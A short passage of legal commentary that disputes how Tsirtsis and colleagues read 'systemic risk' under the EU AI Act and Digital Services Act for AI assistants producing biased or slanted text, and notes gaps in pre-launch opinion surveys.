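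Tsirtsis and colleagues' claims about intention and labelling are well founded, but their reading of systemic risk is more open to dispute. They argue that biased text is unlikely to qualify as a systemic risk under the AI Act, which they read as concerned with illegal, false or discriminatory content. But the act's definition also includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole, if they are significant and can spread at scale.

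They also doubt that a court would treat slanted edits as a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act, because nobody has shown that such edits harm civic debate or voting. But Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on civic discourse and elections, so a platform may have to assess a risk before anyone has proved the harm. Regulators and courts will have to decide how strong the evidence must be.

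Even on the broader reading, none of these provisions specifically requires a company to record public opinion before it launches an assistant. A platform could assess the risk with short per-user tests and find nothing. Researchers who later obtained its data would still need a pre-launch survey, which might not exist.
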